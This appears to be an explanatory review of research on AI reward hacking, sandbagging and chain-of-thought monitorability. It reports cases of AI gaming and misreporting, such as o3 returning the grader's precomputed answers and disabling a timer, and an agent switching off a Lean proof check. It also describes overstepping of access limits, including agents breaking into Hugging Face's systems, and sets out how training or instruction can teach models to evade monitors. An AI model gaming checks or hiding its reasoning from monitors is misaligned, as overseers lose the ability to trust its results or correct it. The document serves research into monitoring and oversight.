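Even a full transcript can omit facts that a reviewer needs. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent's file switched off the check the grader depended on, then supplied an invalid proof. The grader rebuilt the project with that file and gave full marks. The transcript shows the edit but not what the grader did with the file afterwards, which determined whether the edit affected the grade.

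The same agent had also tried to tamper with some stored build files but had given up. Those edits never reached the grader, but a reviewer who had only the transcript might have blamed them.

Zheng and colleagues therefore added records from the computers that run the test, such as which files went to the grader. They tested the system on runs that people had labelled, where a reviewer had to distinguish between a task that merely allowed cheating and a run that had cheated. The system was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that used only transcripts. These figures come from the team that built the system, but they still suggest that a developer who suspects a faulty score should keep the grader's logs as well as the model's reasoning.

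### How cheating distorts a capability estimate

METR tests how well models can do software and AI research tasks without help. *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republished METR's account of how OpenAI's o3 gamed some of these tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed for comparison. It also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

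METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different agent software.

In many cases, o3 described what it was doing in comments on its code, so METR could recognise the cheating without the hidden reasoning. To check whether the reasoning showed it too, METR wrote instructions for a language model to detect cheating in traces, and OpenAI applied them to 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 highest-scoring traces and 10 chosen at random from the rest. The flagged traces confirmed the cheating, but their reasoning about it was very similar to what o3 had written openly.

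One task allowed only a few programming operations, but models often used forbidden ones and got high scores. METR left this task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models had broken the rule to score higher or had forgotten it. The code looks the same in both cases, so the reasoning might have been more useful for this task.

METR also tried changing the instructions, giving o3 one task 20 times with each of five prompts. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80%, and the other three additions produced figures between 70% and 95%. With only 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be chance, but none of the prompts came close to stopping o3 from planning to cheat.

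While estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR showed how much a few such runs can affect an overall result. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. A monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27. People confirmed cheating in 14, and METR changed those passes to failures.

METR also read failed runs by an earlier version of the model. It found seven faulty tasks, some of them ambiguous and some requiring things that the agent had no means of doing. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats both problems:

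| Cheating runs count as | Seven faulty tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Included | 2 h 42 min |
| Failures | Excluded | 3 h 28 min |
| Successes | Included | 3 h 48 min |
| Successes | Excluded | 5 h 15 min |

Rescoring about 4% of the runs lowered the estimate by more than an hour and the top of the 95% confidence interval from ten hours to six. None of this changed METR's conclusion about the model's risks, but a reader comparing two models' time horizons needs to know that METR applied the same rules to both. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by the same proportion, about 28%, so the exclusion didn't favour either model.

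METR seems to have found these 14 cases without the raw reasoning. It had visible traces for only a small set of runs, and said it hoped to analyse traces across all its main evaluations. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, so if it did as well here, it missed about one case. This result is strong evidence that developers can often detect cheating on programming tasks from actions and visible output.

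### Why developers keep traces out of the reward

Penalising a model during training for cheating that appears in its traces can hide the cheating without stopping it, because the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its traces.

A made-up example shows how this happens. A model earns 1 for passing a task and −1 if a monitor catches it cheating, and cheating always produces a pass unless the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 80% of cheating that the model plans openly in its trace, but only 10% of cheating that the trace doesn't mention. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns nothing otherwise. The average rewards are:

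$$\text{open cheating: } 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$$

$$\text{silent cheating: } 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest work: } 0.3$$

The penalty makes open cheating score worse than honest work, but silent cheating still scores highest, so training would strengthen it. The developer would see fewer suspicious traces and might think the problem had gone away. If the developer instead fixed the scoring program so that cheating earned nothing, honest work would score highest.

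The post that Kokotajlo republished recommends this second approach, using the monitor to find the weakness and then repairing the scoring. METR cites studies by Baker and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues as evidence that strong training pressure can teach a model to evade its monitor instead of teaching it not to cheat. It also notes that OpenAI has seen models switch to subtler cheating after being trained against exploits. It remains uncertain how strong the pressure must be before a model starts hiding its reasoning, and METR wanted more experiments on this.

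A developer who does not use traces to calculate the reward loses one way of correcting the model, but can still use them to check whether other corrections worked. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. METR relied on this statement when it interpreted the traces, but could not independently confirm it.

Developers can often repair a training task by removing the opportunity to cheat, without changing the trace. According to Luo and colleagues, DeepSeek found agents looking for answers through unintended routes during reinforcement learning, so it restricted their access to files and networks. Xiaomi used a separate agent to search its training tasks for such routes so that they could be removed.

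### Models that may be holding back

A model's actions are much less informative about whether it is deliberately underperforming. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise its tasks as tests, since earlier models had shown signs of knowing when they were being evaluated. A model that recognised a test could fail on purpose to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. METR needed the reasoning text most for this question, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

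OpenAI gave METR access to raw traces from two versions of the model, and METR examined 81 transcripts. A monitor checked 51 of them and flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but people who read those seven judged all of them false alarms. METR's staff read the other 30 and found no sandbagging either.

The sample is too small to rule sandbagging out. In an earlier test, the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. If it does as well on real ones, finding none in 51 transcripts is still compatible with sandbagging in about 7% of similar runs:

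$$(1 - 0.79 \times 0.072)^{51} \approx 0.05$$

A model could also underperform without writing anything about it. METR called its evidence weak and relied partly on other grounds, such as the model's score being in line with the trend for earlier models and with OpenAI's expectations. Reading traces will reveal less about sandbagging in models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can do more of their reasoning without a trace.

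Some traces contained odd language. In one, the model wrote that some solutions might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR's readers could still follow the argument, but a monitor that searches for particular words might miss a model's private term for something important.

### What case reports leave out

Which runs reviewers read affects which errors they can find. Luo and colleagues read only passing runs, so their corrections could only lower a model's score. METR looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, so excluding those tasks tended to raise the score. METR called this procedure highly biased. A developer who wants an unbiased score has to review passes and failures with equal care.

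Many reports also describe striking cases without establishing how common they are. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answers online, and in some of them the agent didn't use the answers. Zheng and colleagues report cheating in 69% of the runs that people labelled. But people labelled only 456 of more than 31,000 runs, and some of those 456 came from attempts to make agents cheat, so 69% isn't the rate of cheating in ordinary tests.

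Comparing two detection methods can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. METR did this with runs by an older Claude model. Inspecting unusually high scores uncovered three cases of cheating, and a language model found four. Two cases were in both groups, so there were five in all. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6$$

which would mean that one case escaped both. With such small numbers the estimate is very uncertain, and it is too low if well-hidden cheating tends to escape both methods.

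The people who publish these findings often have a stake in them. Scale AI, where Luo and colleagues work, also publishes SWE-bench Pro. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Companies can keep their own embarrassing findings private, so published cases probably aren't typical.

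Outside researchers depend on companies for access to raw traces. For o3, OpenAI ran METR's detector itself and gave METR 25 of the 2,752 traces, ten of them chosen at random. Even if all ten had been free of cheating, up to a quarter of the traces METR never saw could have contained it.

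## Studies of models whose reasoning cannot be read: what is lost and what can replace it

When a company withholds a reasoning trace from outsiders, its own engineers can still read it. But no one can read the reasoning if the model compresses or garbles its text, writes very little, or reasons inside the network without producing any text. An access agreement would let an outsider read a withheld trace but wouldn't help with an empty one.

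### Compressed and garbled text

Davies and Bearman describe reasoning traces that drift from ordinary English into wording that suits the model but is hard for people to follow. They cite a recent report on misaligned agents in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Testers could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. These tests covered only single exchanges. The institute also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read later in a long task, which would make agents harder to debug.

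Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect of compression directly. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reach correct answers with fewer tokens. Another model then rated its traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer they contain. The overall score is the geometric mean:

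$$M = \sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{legibility}}$$

A trace that is perfectly readable (rated 4) but leaves out most of the argument (rated 1) scores 2 overall. On the science questions of GPQA, the average score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, over 200 training steps. A model gave these ratings, and they don't show whether a developer would have found fewer errors in the shorter traces.

### Shorter and empty traces

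The institute also measured how much mathematics Astra can do with no trace. It estimated that, when required to answer immediately, GPT-5.6 Sol solves half of the competition problems that take humans 3.6 minutes, while Astra solves half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may stop writing them. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that more of its traces are empty or nearly empty. If such a model forgot to carry a digit in a sum, even an engineer with full access to its trace might find no written step that shows the mistake.

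### Latent reasoning

Korbak and colleagues argued that an ordinary transformer has to use its written text to carry out long chains of dependent steps. Latent designs remove that requirement, either by feeding something other than text back into the network or by doing more computation before each token.

A continuous-state model feeds the long list of numbers from its last layer straight back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token. Information still returns to the bottom layer, so the model can work through one step after another. For 29 + 57, the list could represent both the 6 and the carried 1, but a reader would see only "The answer is 86".

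Ferreira and colleagues tested two designs of this kind, both of which learn from written reasoning. In CODI, the same network practises with and without written steps, and training pushes its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding internal state, so developers can later use it as a translator. With a Llama model of one billion parameters, accuracy was:

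| How the model reasons | School mathematics | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Latent (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |

In mathematics, latent reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of written steps.

A looped model does more computation before each token by running some of its layers more than once. If a 60-layer network runs its middle 20 layers four times, each token gets 40 + 80 = 120 layers of serial computation, twice as many as without looping. The model can still write a readable trace, but fewer tasks require one.

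According to Davies and Bearman, no developer has confirmed using latent reasoning in a frontier model. Press reports suggest that Astra has a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

### Traces that outsiders cannot read

Outsiders who get summaries of a trace can't rely on always receiving them. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to use such summaries to monitor Astra during its cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of them were missing when the model ran on long simulated tasks.

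Companies have reasons to withhold raw traces. Competitors can use them to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access only for qualified third parties, such as government testers and accredited researchers. Several developers have already given METR raw traces from internal models for a pilot risk assessment.

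### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They fall into three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to find evidence of the change in the trace.
- **Process.** Experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, for example with particular theorems. The monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
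- **Outcome property.** Researchers can measure some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should and 10% of the cases it shouldn't scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

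*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that presents the evaluations, argues that for most practical purposes it is enough for a monitor to identify the aspects of behaviour that matter, without proof that the trace is faithful. That standard is reasonable for catching misconduct but fits debugging less well, because a monitor can correctly report that a model used a hint without showing which step went wrong. The process evaluations come closest to debugging, but a developer who knows which theorem a model used still has to find the mistake.

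In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. The models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, but the confidence studies gave little reason to think an answer is more likely to be right because its trace is long.

OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The company calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison.

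Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outside researchers can repeat much of this work on models whose traces they can read.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran these evaluations on Astra before releasing it in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths when the monitor read only the trace, and generally scored lower when the monitor read everything the model wrote. It scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers.

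Most of the gap in trace monitoring came from short traces that left out the evidence. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but it remained in two others. One of these two used health questions that came with a patient's opinion. As with the professor's hint, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the opinion.

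On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't treat Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer would be more likely to pass such a trace by mistake.

The better scores on actions and answers are partly good news, because in two tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In other tests, the scores were better because the monitor made mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol, or because Astra was worse at hiding a violation that both models committed.

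OpenAI's researchers also instructed Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). They found no sign that it can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the reasoning trace.

Later models have not reversed the decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", as Davies and Bearman report, but called its traces "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

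### What caused it

The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident changes to Astra's architecture had not caused the decline. The company linked the decline to the model's growing ability to do tasks without first putting them into words. The LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* gives the same account and lists recurrent depth, also called looping, among the changes OpenAI ruled out.

These explanations are hard to separate. Looping is one way to give a model more ability to work without words, so the presence of that ability doesn't rule out looping as its source. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the loop and compare their traces at equal accuracy. Outsiders can't do this, but OpenAI may have internal comparisons that rule looping out.

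OpenAI's 2025 comparison of model sizes suggests that more pretraining can make a model harder to monitor, because a larger network can do more computation per token. Reinforcement learning looked less harmful in the same experiments. Over two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, although OpenAI warned that much longer training might have a different effect.

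*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* raises a further possibility that OpenAI didn't consider. Pretraining data may now include many accounts of AI companies monitoring traces, and a model could learn from them. The post also argues that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst news, because if capability alone causes the decline, it can be expected to continue with every more capable model.

### What developers lose

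| Use of the trace | What the developer loses | What remains | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The location of the fault | Actions, tool outputs, and reruns with a changed question | Inferred, though OpenAI measured a related loss in detecting misbehaviour |
| Verification | Cases where a right answer rests on wrong reasoning | Outcome checks, and any solution the model writes out | Inferred from error rates in written solutions |
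| Calibration | Grounds for confidence that a person can inspect | Stated confidence, repeated sampling and probes | Partly measured, by removing traces |

Unreadable reasoning hinders debugging most when a model answers without using tools. If the model returns only 76 for 29 + 57, the developer can't see the missing carry or rerun the model from a corrected step. With agents, the record of actions still provides a good deal of information for debugging.

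A record of an agent's actions may still not show why it took them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation. He wrote that a lack of reasoning traces would have greatly hindered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). His judgment is informed, but nobody repeated the investigation without the traces to see what it would have missed. Any loss would also be measured against a modest baseline, since the automated verifiers in the physics test found the first false step in only about a quarter of flawed solutions.

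In the physics test, about a tenth of the solutions reached the right answer with a false step, which gives an idea of how much verification loses when reasoning can't be read. But the models wrote those solutions for a reader. A developer can also ask a latent reasoner to write out a solution, which a checker can test. So the loss is complete only when the model returns just an answer or can't write a sound argument for it.

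Calibration suffers least when a model's reasoning can't be read, because most ways of getting a confidence figure don't require anyone to read the trace. The model's own confidence estimate may still get worse, as it did when Yoon and colleagues removed a model's trace. That model had no latent reasoning to replace the text, so the result may not carry over to models that have it. Even if the figure is well calibrated, a person deciding whether to accept an answer at 70% confidence would have no reasoning to examine.

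### Program tests and formal proofs

Where a proof checker can be used, it is the most complete replacement for verifying an answer by reading the model's reasoning. It tests every inference in a Lean proof against the rules of logic, whether the model found the proof by writing steps, by latent reasoning or by luck. If the proof fails, the checker reports the line it rejected, which locates the fault in the proof, though not in the model's reasoning.

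Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. Suppose a word problem asks for the total of 29 apples and 57 pears, and the model misreads it and proves that 29 + 75 = 104. Lean will accept the proof because the equation is true, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the question. Most questions in medicine or law have no formal version. The checker also has to run properly, which it didn't in the case Zheng and colleagues described.

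Program tests apply more widely but prove less, since they cover only the inputs that someone chose. Suppose a model writes an addition program that drops the carry from the units column. Two random units digits produce a carry 45% of the time, so five random sums would all miss the bug with probability

$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

Rarer faults are much harder to catch. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred random tests.

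Tests are also poor at catching an agent that gets around the task, as several models did on SWE-bench Pro. Luo and colleagues established most of those violations from the agents' commands, so a complete record of an agent's actions can partly replace a missing reasoning trace.

### Probes on latent reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether probes can replace a readable trace. They compared models that wrote out their reasoning steps, models that reasoned in latent states and models that answered immediately, and tried to detect when each had relied on a hint.

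The hints gave the correct answer. Suppose a model answers 76 to 29 + 57 on its own, but 86 after a user adds "I think the answer is 86". That model relied on the hint, while a model that would have answered 86 anyway did not. The monitor is given only the run with the hint, so it has to distinguish these cases without knowing what the model would have answered alone. A rule that flags every answer matching the hint would wrongly flag the second model.

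The latent models were poorly suited to the study as released. On school mathematics, adding the correct answer as a hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models to use hints, after which every model scored above 93% when given the correct answer. They saved versions during training to compare models that relied on hints to different degrees.

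The most consistent monitor, a probe that read the network's activations at the answer, worked across both tasks and all types of reasoning. This suggests that the activations still contain evidence of the hint's influence when the network writes the answer. Monitors that read the written reasoning steps could match the probe in mathematics.

The researchers also translated the latent states into words, using either SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens, which passes an internal state through the network's output layer to see which tokens it makes most likely. Monitors trained on these translations did about as well as the trace readers in mathematics but not on commonsense questions. On new datasets, monitoring held up for mathematics but worsened for question answering.

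So monitors can detect some features of a model's reasoning even when people can't read it. But these were very small models that had learned to rely on hints through special training, and the monitors were built to detect only one behaviour. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. An engineer reading a trace can notice a missing carry, a misread question or a fault that nobody had thought of, while this probe would give only a score for hint use. Probes for correctness have a similar weakness, as the one in the confidence studies was poorly calibrated on data unlike its training data. Customers of closed models can't use probes because they don't receive activations.

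### Asking for more text

Developers can also question the model afterwards, which takes fewer resources. OpenAI kept the original trace and answer in the context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint to choose its answer. Monitors that read the new reasoning did better, especially when the first trace was short. Repeating the question improved results further. Monitors that saw the model's reply but not the new reasoning gained less.

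Asking follow-up questions suits a developer who needs to examine only a few answers, because only those answers require extra computation. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. They also depend on the new reasoning being readable, so follow-up questions would help little with a model that reasons entirely in latent states.

### Training models to write more informative traces

Anwar and colleagues tried to restore the trace itself. Their method rewards a trace for making the model's output more predictable. The model writes *n* traces and outputs for the same prompt *x*. If *z_i* is a trace and *o_i* the output that followed it, the reward is

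$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where |*o_i*| is the length of the output in tokens.

Suppose a model writes two traces for 29 + 57. In the first it carries the 1 and gets 86, and in the second it forgets to carry and gets 76. If the model gives 86 a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5. If the answer is one token long, the reward for the first trace is then ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both traces read "I'll add the numbers", the model gives 86 the same probability after each, and the reward is zero.

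A model could also earn this reward with a private code, writing "blue" before 86 and "green" before 76. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if the outputs it tends to give after a trace differ from those the original model would give after the same trace. In the original model, "blue" did not make 86 more likely, so learning to link them would incur the penalty. They also concentrate training on the less informative traces, since improving the already informative ones would raise the average without helping where a monitor has the least information.

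They first applied the method to the model they had compressed:

| Questions | Score before compression | Score after | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |

On GPQA, a developer could therefore recover more than half of what compression removed while keeping four-fifths of the savings. Recovery was much weaker on AIME, where the missing steps matter more for debugging because the arguments are long.

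A second experiment used a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming problems without mentioning it in its trace. The researchers ran their method with and without the penalty on private codes:

| Model | Runs that cheat | Cheating that the monitor catches | Other runs wrongly flagged | Runs that truly solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
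| Without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| With the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all runs to about 17%. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating, so most of the drop came from the model cheating less. Anwar and colleagues expected both effects, because a model can write a more informative trace either by revealing its strategy or by switching to a strategy that its trace already describes well.

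The method trains on traces, which many developers avoid because penalising suspicious content can teach a model to hide it. Anwar and colleagues reduce that risk by using no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. They also found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control what it writes, after allowing for trace length. The approach looks promising for short and compressed traces. It can't help when a model writes no trace, and the ratings don't show whether people find more errors in the improved traces.

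### The case for writing less

Reasoning tokens take time and cost money. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, a trace of 10,000 tokens costs 40 cents, and a million such traces cost $400,000. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional work while using 22% fewer output tokens. On another test, it scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show how much shorter the reasoning became, because output tokens include the final answer.

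Models can also answer more accurately when they write less. On the commonsense questions, both latent models did better than the model that wrote out its steps, and the model that answered immediately did best. A developer gains little from a readable trace on questions where writing one makes the model less accurate, because a more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to debug.

The case is weaker where errors are serious or outcomes can't be checked. A developer might then accept the monitorability tax by running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that this might become necessary in high-stakes uses. But each company bears the cost itself, and Davies and Bearman expect developers to hesitate if they can't be sure competitors will do the same.

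### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish five indicators. They scored 21 candidates on qualities such as how informative each would be and whether outsiders could verify it, then chose at least one for each condition that monitoring depends on. They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and gave all three companies the same marks:

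| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Audit result for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, for qualified third parties | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests that catch different failures | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | Partial |
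| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the trace than with actions alone | Full |

Equal marks may reflect different amounts of disclosure. The companies use different tasks and definitions, so even their uplift figures aren't comparable, and most results come from private tests that nobody else can repeat. The two authors scored the candidates themselves without defining the middle of the scale, and they describe close rankings as indicative.

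Access to design details would help settle the dispute over Astra, because a third party could check how much the model computes between tokens. Legibility and faithfulness scores help anyone who debugs from traces. Detection and uplift concern harmful behaviour, so a good score on either wouldn't show that an engineer can find a wrong step in a calculation, and none of the five covers calibration.

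Publishing the figures also doesn't oblige a company to act on them. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice makes such a report an official filing to the AI Office.
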